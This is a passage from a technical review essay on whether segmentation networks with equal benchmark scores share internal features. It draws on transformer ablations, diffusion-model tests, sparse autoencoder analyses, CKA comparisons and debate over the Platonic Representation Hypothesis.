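In TransFuse, TransBTS and UTNet, the features at the transformer blocks were also nearly the same with and without the transformer. In TransUNet and SwinUNETR, the features differed at those blocks but were similar again by the final layer. These two cases fit the idea that networks with close scores can have similar final features even when their intermediate features differ.

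CoTr and UNETR show that final-layer CKA is a poor guide to performance. CoTr did as well without its transformer, even though its final features changed more than they would with a new seed. Removing UNETR's transformer made it clearly worse but hardly changed its final features. One possible reason for the UNETR result is that both versions separate large organs from the background, which would dominate CKA, but differ in finer details that matter for Dice.

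The amount of training data can affect how much the transformer contributes. Wald and colleagues repeated the test with between 1% and 100% of 1,000 CT scans. The transformer's advantage grew with more data in four of the nine networks, including SwinUNETR and TransFuse, but showed no clear growth in the other five.

### Close scores, different dependence on attention

Wald and colleagues also designed a network, Primus, in which transformer blocks hold about 99% of the parameters. It divides a scan into cubes of 8×8×8 voxels and turns each cube into a token, a list of numbers that the transformer processes. They tried five ways to make the tokens, from a single linear projection to a small convolutional network, and trained each version with and without the transformer. The table shows the average Dice over four datasets, in percent.

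| How the network makes tokens | With transformer | Without transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One projection | 87.91 | 19.78 |
| Three smaller projections | 88.63 | 36.30 |
| Plain convolutions | 88.62 | 64.08 |
| A few residual convolution blocks | 88.91 | 83.98 |
| More residual convolution blocks | 89.11 | 87.48 |

All five networks score within 1.2 points of each other with the transformer, but their scores range from 20 to 87 without it. The second and third networks differ by 0.01 points with the transformer and by almost 28 without it. These figures come from one split of the data, so small differences may be noise, but a gap of 28 points is much too large to be noise.

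The same kind of transformer can thus be essential in one network and nearly redundant in another with almost the same score. We cannot tell from a benchmark score how the work is divided between a network's parts, or whether two networks compute different features, since convolutions might compute much the same features as a transformer would.

Two versions of a model can score alike on one dataset but not on others. In the network with the most convolution blocks, removing the transformer changed Dice on heart MRI from 93.10 to 93.17. On the other three datasets, which cover abdominal organs, kidney tumors and liver tumors, it lowered Dice by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

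The paper also reports nearly equal average scores for two complete systems with very different designs. Over nine datasets, PrimusV2-M, whose tokens come from a few residual convolution blocks, averaged 81.43, and ResEnc-L, a purely convolutional U-Net, averaged 81.48. Their scores on individual datasets differed by up to 2.4 points, with PrimusV2-M ahead on brain metastases and ResEnc-L ahead on organs in the head and neck. The two systems would be good candidates for a feature comparison, but Wald and colleagues used CKA only within each of the nine older architectures.

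### Equal scores with and without a noisy mask

Yang and colleagues studied diffusion models, which many researchers have adapted from generating images to segmenting them. During training, the network receives an image and a noisy copy of the correct mask, and it learns to recover either the clean mask or the noise. When it segments a new image, it isn't given a mask, so it starts from random noise and turns that into a mask, often in many steps.

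The image alone usually contains enough information to predict the mask, so a diffusion model could score well without using the noisy mask. To test whether this happens, Yang and colleagues retrained twelve published methods on abdominal CT, heart MRI and photographs of skin lesions, using ten random seeds for every combination of method, dataset and experimental condition.

One condition replaced the noisy mask with pure noise, and another replaced it with a noisy mask from a different case. If the network could recover its original Dice after training under these conditions, it did not need the correct noisy mask. The third condition was an image-only version, trained without the noisy mask or the step-by-step process, that kept as much of the same image-processing network as possible.

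The image-only version counted as similar if the 90% confidence interval for the mean difference in Dice lay entirely within a margin. The margin was one standard deviation of the original model's Dice across its ten seeds, or about 1.5 to 2.1 points. Unlike most comparisons of close scores, this equivalence test can provide evidence that the two versions perform similarly.

One method was incompatible with one dataset, which left 35 combinations. The image-only version performed similarly in 19, better in nine and worse in four, and the results were inconclusive in three. In 15 combinations, the original method recovered its performance without the correct noisy mask. In the other 20, its performance fell by more than the margin, usually far more.

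In seven of those 20 combinations, the image-only version tied with the original. The table gives mean Dice in percent. The last column shows results for the diffusion model retrained with pure noise instead of the noisy mask.

| Method and dataset | Diffusion model | Image-only version | Diffusion model with pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDSeg, abdominal CT | 90.56 | 90.55 | 77.69 |
| BerDiff, abdominal CT | 88.24 | 88.26 | 14.92 |
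| MedSegDiff-V2, abdominal CT | 81.19 | 81.09 | 12.24 |
| EnsemDiff, heart MRI | 89.77 | 89.80 | 2.96 |
| MedSegDiff-V2, heart MRI | 72.25 | 72.31 | 7.65 |
| BerDiff, skin lesions | 90.17 | 90.10 | 32.81 |
| TSLDSeg, skin lesions | 90.30 | 90.39 | 30.75 |

Each row compares two models with equal scores, one of which needs an input during training that the other never receives.

### Why the noisy mask matters

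Whether a method needed the noisy mask depended on how it produced its final mask. Some methods train the network to predict the mask directly, which it can do from the image. Others train it to predict the noise and then subtract that noise from the noisy mask. If m is the true value of a pixel in the mask and ε is the noise, the noisy value is y = a·m + b·ε, where a and b set the amount of noise. With ε̂ as the network's estimate of the noise, the reconstructed mask value is

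m̂ = (y − b·ε̂) / a.

Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and the pixel belongs to the object, so m = 1. If the noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 1.1, and the diffusion network has to output 0.5 for the reconstruction to give 1. If the noise is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.5, and it has to output −0.5. An image-only network can output 1 in both cases. The final masks match, but the diffusion network's output has to change with the noise.

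The tied models therefore differ in at least one internal quantity. They may not differ in much else, because the diffusion network might extract the same features from the image and then combine them with the noisy mask near the end. Yang and colleagues did not compare activations, so the extent of the difference is unknown.

The formula also helps explain the sharp drops in Dice. If the noisy mask comes from another case, a network that predicts the noise perfectly will reconstruct that case's mask, so the noise target conflicts with the segmentation target. This conflict is not the whole explanation, because when Yang and colleagues removed the noise target from four methods that also had a segmentation target, all four still lost more than the margin without the correct noisy mask.

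They also modified five methods that had not needed the noisy mask, so that the mask had to pass through the noise reconstruction. All five then depended on the noisy mask on all three datasets. In 14 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset, the modified method had a lower Dice score than the original, even with the correct noisy mask. Training can therefore make a network depend on an input without improving the masks it predicts.

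For SDSeg on abdominal CT, each version's Dice had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across seeds, but the difference between two runs with the same seed number had a standard deviation of only about 0.14. This implies a correlation above 0.99, which is surprisingly high for separately trained networks that receive different inputs. Treating the runs as independent widens the interval for the difference from ±0.08 to about ±1.2, which is still within the margin of 1.57, so the tie holds. The other six ties also hold under this assumption.

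The intervals cover variation between seeds but not the choice of test images, and the abdominal test set has only ten scans. A different set of patients could break some of the ties.

### Splitting activations into features

Removing components shows what a network needs but not what its features encode. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help with this. It is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations x as a longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from z:

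z = TopK(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². Each entry of z, called a latent, has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Because few latents can be active at once, each tends to respond to something more specific than a typical channel does.

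In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained SAEs on one middle layer each of a SegFormer and a U-Net that both segmented gliomas, a type of brain tumor, in MRI scans. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as the layer had channels, with an average of 32 active at a time.

An automatic procedure then labeled each latent. It took the images that activated the latent most strongly and measured how much of the activation fell inside the tumor, along its boundary or elsewhere in the brain. Several latents often responded to the same type of tissue but differed in location or shape.

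Background latents dominated in both networks on 100 adult scans, but tumor latents accounted for 28.8% of latent usage in the SegFormer and 2.8% in the U-Net. Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a clear difference in how the two architectures use their features.

The study does not show that the two models were equally accurate. The SegFormer's mean Dice was 65% for edema (swelling around the tumor), 80% for enhancing tumor and 81% for the necrotic core, but the paper gives no corresponding scores for the U-Net. The U-Net may have been less accurate, in which case the tenfold gap would not be between models that score alike.

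The choice of layer could also account for much of the gap, because the share of tumor latents depends on depth even within one network. Ahmed and colleagues found that the early layers of a SegFormer trained on scans of children had diffuse latents with little activation inside tumors, while the late layers had latents concentrated on tumors. A middle layer of a U-Net may be at an earlier stage of processing than a middle layer of a SegFormer, and the U-Net's later layers may encode tumors just as strongly.

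A background latent may still be relevant to tumors. Some latents were active across healthy tissue but weaker inside the tumor, and a network could use them to outline the tumor by marking the tissue around it. The automatic labeling would classify their activation as background.

### Matching latents between models

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents. Ahmed and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every latent in one SAE and every latent in the other, once for encoder vectors and once for decoder vectors. For each set of similarities, they used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted two latents as shared if both pairings matched them and both similarities were at least 0.8.

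The study compared SegFormers trained on data from four groups: adults with glioma, children with glioma, patients with glioma in sub-Saharan Africa, and healthy adults. It did not match latents between the SegFormer and the U-Net.

| Training groups | Shared latents |
|---|---|
| Adult glioma and pediatric glioma | 58.9% |
| Adult glioma and sub-Saharan African glioma | 43.2% |
| Adult glioma and healthy adults | 36.1% |
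| Pediatric glioma and sub-Saharan African glioma | 33.9% |
| Pediatric glioma and healthy adults | 28.9% |
| Sub-Saharan African glioma and healthy adults | 19.2% |

Different training data seems to lead to partly different features, even in the same architecture. But the percentages of shared latents have no baseline from two SegFormers trained on the same data with different seeds. If two such models shared only 60% of their latents, the adult and pediatric models would be about as similar as two runs on the same scans.

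An unmatched latent may reflect a difference between two SAEs rather than between the networks they were trained on. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from a language model, changing only the seed. In one case, only about 30% of the latents matched. SAEs that use TopK were especially sensitive to the seed, and Ahmed and colleagues used a variant of TopK.

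Ahmed and colleagues got the same matches when they repeated the matching on random subsets of the latents. The pairing is therefore stable for two given SAEs, but retrained SAEs might have different latents.

Comparing weight vectors also assumes that each channel has the same role in both networks, but channel order is arbitrary. Reordering one SegFormer's channels would reorder the entries of every encoder and decoder vector, so few would still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the originals. Unrelated directions in a 300-channel space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 in absolute value.

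The high percentages in the table therefore suggest that the networks shared a starting point, such as the same pretrained weights. For networks that don't share one, researchers could match latents by how closely their activations correlate on the same images. That method would also work between a SegFormer and a U-Net, even though they have different numbers of channels.

### Do the latents affect the mask?

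A latent can be active without affecting the mask. Ahmed and colleagues tested for an effect by steering, which means changing a latent's value and passing the altered activations through the rest of the network.

In the SegFormer trained on adults, steering latents that were not shared by all four models changed Dice strongly on adult scans and weakly on scans from the other groups. Steering latents shared by all four had little effect, similar to steering random latents. The shared latents mostly encoded background, boundaries and stable anatomy.

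A similarity score could therefore be high because two models represent healthy anatomy alike, even if the features that control their tumor masks differ. Two models could also be more alike than the matching test suggests, because a latent that fails the test might still have a close equivalent in the other model.

Steering also changed performance on unfamiliar data. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the adult model to children's scans, its Dice for edema was 39.4%, largely because it marked edema where there was none. Suppressing the edema latents raised this to 74.2%. Removing small disconnected regions from the mask, a common cleanup step that doesn't use the network's features, raised it to 60.0% but worsened the masks for the other tumor classes.

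These gains are probably optimistic, because Ahmed and colleagues tried a wide range of steering strengths and used the true masks to measure the effect of each, which would be impossible in a clinic. But a change of 35 points is still good evidence that the latents affect the mask, which is what we want to learn here.

In the U-Net, amplifying the selected latents improved transfer in both directions between adults and children. In the SegFormer, improving transfer from adults to children required suppressing the selected latents instead. The two networks might use their features differently, but the researchers selected latents separately for each network, which could also explain the result.

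Another test in the paper is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. Ahmed and colleagues took activations from one network, encoded them with both the adult and the pediatric SAE, and swapped the values of the matched latents. The activation patterns stayed nearly the same, which they treat as causal evidence that the features are shared. But they had matched latents by the similarity of their encoder vectors, and latents with similar encoder vectors respond similarly to the same input. The swap would probably have changed little even if the two segmentation networks used those features differently.

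### The same encoder with different pretraining

Comparing networks with the same architecture avoids some of these problems, because their layers correspond. Two 2026 studies used CKA to examine segmentation networks whose encoders were pretrained differently.

In *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026) pretrained the same encoder with nine methods on 10,412 unlabeled CT scans. The methods included restoring hidden parts of a scan, predicting how far a scan had been rotated, and giving similar features to different views of the same scan. They then trained the networks to segment organs and tumors.

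With plenty of labeled scans, several methods scored nearly the same. DINO and iBOT, which train a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, both had a mean Dice of 0.86 on abdominal organs and 0.71 on lung tumors. A network with no pretraining scored 0.82 and 0.66.

Measured by CKA, iBOT kept more of its pretrained features than DINO did when the networks learned to segment CT scans. The contrast was clearest with only five or ten labeled scans, where accuracy also varied more between methods. But Jiang and Veeraraghavan compared each network with its own pretrained version, not with the other networks. DINO and iBOT began with different features, so how much each changed doesn't establish whether they ended up with similar features.

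Rangnekar, Miranda and colleagues made the more direct comparison in *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation* (2026). They trained two copies of Swin UNETR, a network with a transformer encoder and a convolutional decoder, on MRI scans of 169 patients with rectal cancer. One copy's encoder had been pretrained on 5,050 CT scans, while the other copy started from random weights and trained for twice as long. They did the same with SMIT, a similar network, using 10,432 CT scans for the pretraining.

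They scored the networks on 247 other patients using surface Dice, which measures how well the outlines of two masks agree, here to within 2 mm.

| Network | Median surface Dice, pretrained | Median surface Dice, random start | Tumors found, pretrained | Tumors found, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR | 0.621 | 0.624 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| SMIT | 0.624 | 0.618 | 91.1% | 88.3% |

For Swin UNETR, the difference in surface Dice was not significant (p = 0.110). Rangnekar and colleagues did not test for equivalence, but the two medians are only 0.003 apart. For SMIT, the pretrained copy had a small but significant advantage.

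In both cases, they found only limited differences in CKA between the pretrained and randomly initialized copies across the layers. They plotted the CKA values without listing them, so it is hard to compare similarity precisely with each difference in score. Still, the result suggests that two encoders that start out very different can reach similar features as well as similar scores.

The CKA comparison may miss features specific to the tumor. Rangnekar and colleagues first averaged the activations into an 8×8×8 grid. Their scans had 1 mm voxels, and the networks processed blocks of 128×128×64 voxels. The median volume of the tumors that the pretrained SMIT found was about 13,000 mm³, or roughly 1% of a block. The rest was mostly surrounding anatomy, which both copies might represent alike even if they represented the tumor differently.

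Another pair of Swin UNETR models in the study had less similar features. Both began with the same pretrained encoder, but one was trained on cubic blocks and the other on flatter blocks that better fit the MRI scans. The flatter blocks raised surface Dice by only 0.005, which was not significant in a paired comparison (p = 0.118). But in the deepest layers, the features of the model trained on flatter blocks differed more from those of the pretrained encoder. If the two models had the same features, both would differ from the encoder by the same amount. Some of the gap may come from the different input shapes, though, and the study did not compare the two models directly.

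A baseline CKA score between two copies that both started from random weights would help show whether pretraining had any lasting effect on the features that CKA can detect.

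## Do accurate models converge on the same features?

In the rectal cancer study by Rangnekar and colleagues, two encoders with very different starting points reached similar features as well as similar scores. Some researchers expect neural networks in general to develop more similar features as they get better. If they are right, equal scores from two accurate segmentation models are fair evidence that the models' features match.

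People who discuss this idea often treat three claims as one: that similarity rises with performance across many models, that good models are very similar in absolute terms, and that any two models with the same score are similar. The first can be true without the other two. If average similarity rose from 0.1 to 0.2 as models improved, the trend would be real but similarity would still be low, and a particular pair could be well above or below the average.

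### Early comparisons of architectures

Much of the early work on representational similarity dealt only with computer vision, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and mostly compared image classifiers. Lu and colleagues list several results that support convergence. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learn more similar representations. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that networks that generalize well are more alike across random initializations than networks that overfit. Grigg and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained with and without labels have very similar middle layers but different final ones.

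Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith compared wide and deep classifiers in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2021). In large networks, they found long blocks of consecutive layers with nearly the same representation, dominated by a single direction of variance. Representations outside these blocks were often similar across networks of different width and depth, but those inside were unique to each network. Wide and deep networks with similar overall accuracy also made different errors, and some classes were easier for one kind than for the other.

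*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) compares vision transformers with ResNets, a common type of convolutional network. This is the closest comparison to a U-Net against a SegFormer. Representations were much more similar across a vision transformer's layers than across a ResNet's. The two architectures had some similar representations, but the ResNet needed many more layers to compute ones like those in the transformer's lowest layers. A convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from across the image, which attention lets a transformer do from the start.

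### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the boldest version of the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and captions are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover the structure behind both.

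Their main measure, mutual nearest neighbors, is a variant of nearest-neighbor overlap. It divides the number of shared neighbors by k, so two models that share five of ten neighbors score 0.5.

Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance. The models that solved the most tasks were the most similar to each other.

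The models in this comparison differ far more in ability than tied models do. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets trained with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to tell related inputs from unrelated ones, and many of these ResNets were trained only on synthetic images. The trend may therefore largely reflect whether a network was trained on realistic photographs.

The hypothesis became well known for a comparison in which Huh and colleagues gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely a caption's nearest neighbors in that model matched the corresponding image's nearest neighbors in the vision models. But the matching scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the paper leaves open whether the gap is noise or a major difference.

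CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. Huh and colleagues considered CKA too strict for their purpose because it also compares the distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### Why good models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. The first is that a representation has to support every task a model performs, and each extra task rules out some candidates. If one candidate in ten could support any given task, and the tasks were independent, only one in a thousand could support three. A harder task should also leave fewer candidates, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. By this argument, two models that segment 150 classes well should have more in common than two that only find polyps.

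Capacity is another reason. If a task has a best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations instead. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it, whatever their architecture.

However, a larger network can also express more complicated solutions, so capacity alone could lead to more variety. The remaining reason is a bias towards simplicity. Training tends to find simple solutions, partly because of penalties such as weight decay, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Consistent with this, Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noise in the weights can determine a linear network's hidden representation.

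For contrastive learning, there is also a mathematical argument. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. If P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together, the ideal feature vectors satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant.

The logarithm depends only on how often things occur together in the world, so every network that reaches this ideal has the same dot products between samples, up to a constant. Any two such networks therefore have a linear CKA of 1. The result extends to captions if they correspond one to one with states of the world, which real captions don't. It also doesn't cover the usual training of segmentation models, which learn to predict labels. At most, it applies to an encoder's pretraining.

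Even if few solutions remain, they need not resemble each other. A harder set of polyp images would reduce the number of networks that succeed, but a readout with 64 channels and two classes would still leave 63 directions in which the features could vary without changing the prediction. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems that have to perform well on many tasks. A polyp model is a special-purpose system, and they write that such systems may rely on shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Consistent with this limit, they found that the image encoder CLIP became less similar to language models after further training on image classification alone.

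### Does similarity rise with performance?

Better models are usually larger, and size alone can raise a similarity score. Wider layers inflate CKA when there are few samples, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling which image went with which caption. They recomputed the best score over all pairs of layers for many shuffles and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

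(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, and any negative result counts as zero. A raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if τ is 0.30, but 0.37 if τ is 0.05.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for mutual nearest neighbors it stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that as models improve, they become more alike in which samples they place close together, but not in the distances between them. They described this as a refinement of the original hypothesis rather than a refutation, and named it after Plato's student Aristotle.

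*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a broader form of convergence. Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbor overlap looks only at small neighborhoods and ignores exact distances. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a measure that also ignores exact distances but covers the whole dataset. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the samples with the smallest total length. For n samples, each model's tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. This score generally rose with model size even after the correction, so the agreement is not limited to small neighborhoods.

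You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. If a link has length D₁ in one model and D₂ in the other, after each model's distances are put on a common scale, its weight is

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where τ now sets how strict the test is. The trend flattened as they made the test stricter. But the strict versions demand a great deal. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1 and only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. Few separately trained networks could pass the second test, so the flat trend doesn't mean that distances are unrelated.

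Measured agreement also depends on the number of samples. In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and two models can agree on them just because nothing more similar is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbors, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Agreement remained stable when the neighborhood was kept at 1% of the dataset. The two models agreed on broad categories, such as cars, but not on which car was most like another.

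The tendency of better language models to match the vision model more closely also depended on this coarse comparison. With a million samples and ten neighbors, better language models matched it no more closely than weaker ones did. Even on the original 1,024 samples, recent language models were less similar to the vision model than the earlier trend predicted from their reasoning test scores.

There is good evidence that similarity rises with performance across large and varied collections of models, when the measure compares which samples the models represent as broadly alike. The corrections and larger datasets mostly concern pairs that match a vision model with a language model. Segmentation models all work from images, and for pairs of image models the critics' own figures are more favorable to convergence.

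### How similar are good vision models?

Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same kind, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, and found nearest-neighbor agreement between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger datasets. Two such models shared about four to six of their ten nearest neighbors, chosen from as many as 15 million candidates. That is far more than chance would produce, but about half of the neighbors still differed.

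Another measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), gave higher scores. It computes the distances between all pairs of samples in each model, then correlates the two sets of distances. On a standard set of classification photographs, vision models from the same family scored about 0.95, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored about 0.82. The paper counts these two as different families, but DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, so less closely related models might score lower.

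How similar two models appear depends considerably on the measure. The similarity between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that between two vision models by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by RSA. Koepke and colleagues attribute this gap to CKA's emphasis on a few broad directions of variation.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this a general objection, arguing that assessing the Platonic hypothesis requires specifying which differences between representations to ignore. If any invertible linear map is allowed, agreement can be almost automatic when there are few samples, but models with different widths and training objectives will generally fail a test that requires all distances to match.

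*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a recent defense of the hypothesis, specifies that models' representations may differ by a rotation. For each word or image class, it finds the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word or class. A rotation fitted on some words approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fitting. Putting a word's rotated direction into the text input of an image generator changed the object in the picture.

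Unlike a CKA score, this is evidence about how representations affect the output. But the test would be of little use for comparing two polyp models, because each has a single direction that separates polyp from background, and some rotation can always turn one direction into the other.

Researchers also disagree about what a high similarity score means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a channel is active on both polyps and shiny reflections, it might represent polyps and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "polyp or reflection" and always be right. Two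 models that share this channel could have a high similarity score in either case.

### Do close scores go with similar features?

A trend across many models is only weak evidence about one pair of equally accurate models. If the correlation between two models' gap in accuracy and their CKA were −0.3, the gap would account for 9% of the variance in CKA. The standard deviation of CKA among equally accurate pairs would then typically be about 95% of that among all pairs.

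In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) computed the linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets and compared it with the pair's difference in classification accuracy.

| Type of dataset | Example | Do pairs with closer accuracy have higher CKA? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images from many domains | ImageNet | Weakly on ImageNet, with large differences between datasets |
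| Everyday images from one domain | Flowers | Strongly |
| Structured images | Textures | Strongly, but there were few such datasets |
| Specialized images | Tissue samples | Weakly in every case |

Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of highly accurate models with dissimilar representations on ImageNet, but none when the task was to tell flowers apart. They suggest that varied scenes offer several ways to identify an object, including from its surroundings, while flowers offer fewer useful features.

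Street scenes are more like ImageNet in this respect, since a model could recognize a road by its texture, its position or the cars on it. Medical images belong with the specialized datasets, where accuracy was least informative about similarity. The models were general-purpose, so the result might differ for networks trained on medical images. Still, these findings contradict the claim that any two accurate models with equal scores have similar features, at least when similarity is measured with CKA.

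The models clustered by similarity mainly according to training objective, such as predicting labels or matching images with text, with no obvious clustering by architecture or size. A U-Net and a SegFormer trained from scratch on the same labels may therefore be more alike than two copies of one transformer with different pretraining. Choi and colleagues' results partly fit this, since transformers of similar size but different pretraining often failed on different images.

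### Easy features dominate

A similarity score can also be misleading because some features account for much more of a network's activity than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments they first reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). In one, a small network learned to classify binary strings in two independent ways, one using an easy feature (a linear function of the inputs) and the other using a hard, highly nonlinear feature. The network classified new examples perfectly in both ways, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

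High-variance features dominate CKA, so sharing a low-variance feature barely changes the score. Suppose that two networks each give half their variance to the same easy feature and spread the other half equally over ten directions, one of which encodes a hard feature. If the networks share only the easy feature, their linear CKA is 0.91, and sharing the hard feature too raises it only to 0.92. In segmentation models with equal accuracy, the easy feature might be brightness and the hard one whether a crack continues across a gap.

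Lampinen and colleagues found such effects when they compared networks using RSA. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

Training order explains part of this, because networks learn easy features first and represent them more strongly. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Nonlinear features can also take several forms that no linear map can convert into each other. For example, the function XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. One network could compute it from the units "a but not b" and "b but not a", and another from "a or b" and "not both". Both networks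 compute XOR correctly, but the first has identical hidden activations when both inputs are true and when both are false. The second has different activations in those two cases, but identical activations when only a is true and when only b is true. If all four combinations are equally common, the linear CKA between the two hidden layers is only 0.20.

Similarity scores can overstate how alike two equally accurate models are when both share strong, easy features, or understate it when they compute the same hard feature in different ways. The clearest demonstrations come from small networks and artificial data, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

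### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so the picture shows the network's output at every position. The two pictures are effectively identical, so the networks compute nearly the same function over the pixel grid. Each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

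One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favorites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the networks that generated the chosen pictures. To make the second network, the researchers rewrote the evolved one as an ordinary layered network, randomized its weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units formed a disorderly patchwork, and the symmetry appeared only at the output.

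Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights altered the height of the mouth or made the skull wink while the rest of the picture stayed coherent. In the trained network, changes distorted the skull and nearly always broke its symmetry. They call the trained network's representation fractured, because it computes one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other.

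One objection is that the trained network might have equally tidy features, spread across combinations of units. But the difference between the networks remained when the units were recombined using principal component analysis. It also remained when all the weights were changed together in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how one describes the units. Gradient descent also produced fractured representations in networks with standard ReLU units.

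This pair is better evidence than networks built by hand to match each other, because a standard training method produced one of them. But the other came from people choosing pictures they liked, whereas a U-Net and a SegFormer are normally both trained by gradient descent. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much two networks trained that way differ. Drawing a single picture is also a very narrow task, so the argument from many tasks gives no reason to expect convergence here.

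The evidence for fractured representations in larger models is more indirect. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got a similar sum with chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. This suggests that it used different computations for the same arithmetic, but the error doesn't show what they were. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds, without experiments, that training only to reduce prediction error systematically produces such representations.

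### From whole images to pixels

The main studies for and against the Platonic hypothesis compare representations of whole images. Huh et al., Gröger et al. and Ciernik et al. all use one vector per image, often a summary token or an average over positions. Two models could both represent two street photographs as similar but encode the edge of the curb quite differently, and a segmentation score depends on that edge.

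The difference between coarse and fine agreement is likely to matter more for pixels. A thousand images with a 128×128 grid give 16 million feature vectors, about as many samples as in the largest test by Koepke and colleagues. Two models might both classify a pixel as road but differ in which other road pixels have the most similar features. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling correction would also need to change, because it assumes that samples are interchangeable, and neighboring pixels are not.

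Some evidence comes from features within an image. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found individual units, which they called Rosetta neurons, that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. This is a stronger form of sharing than a high CKA indicates, but it doesn't show how much of each model these neurons make up or whether a segmentation readout would use them.

The Swin UNETR pair from the rectal cancer study is closer to segmentation models with equal scores and fits the hypothesis, but its two encoders shared an architecture and training labels. It is reasonable to expect some agreement between a U-Net and a SegFormer with the same score on the broad classes that both have to separate. Measurements on that pair are needed to determine whether they also share the features used to place a boundary or connect a broken crack.

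## When does an internal difference change what a model does?

Suppose a U-Net finds cracks in concrete because they are dark, and a SegFormer finds them because they are long and thin. If every crack in the benchmark is dark, long and thin, the two models can produce the same masks and get the same score. Their masks would differ on images with an oil stain or a crack full of pale dust, because the U-Net would mark the stain and miss the crack.

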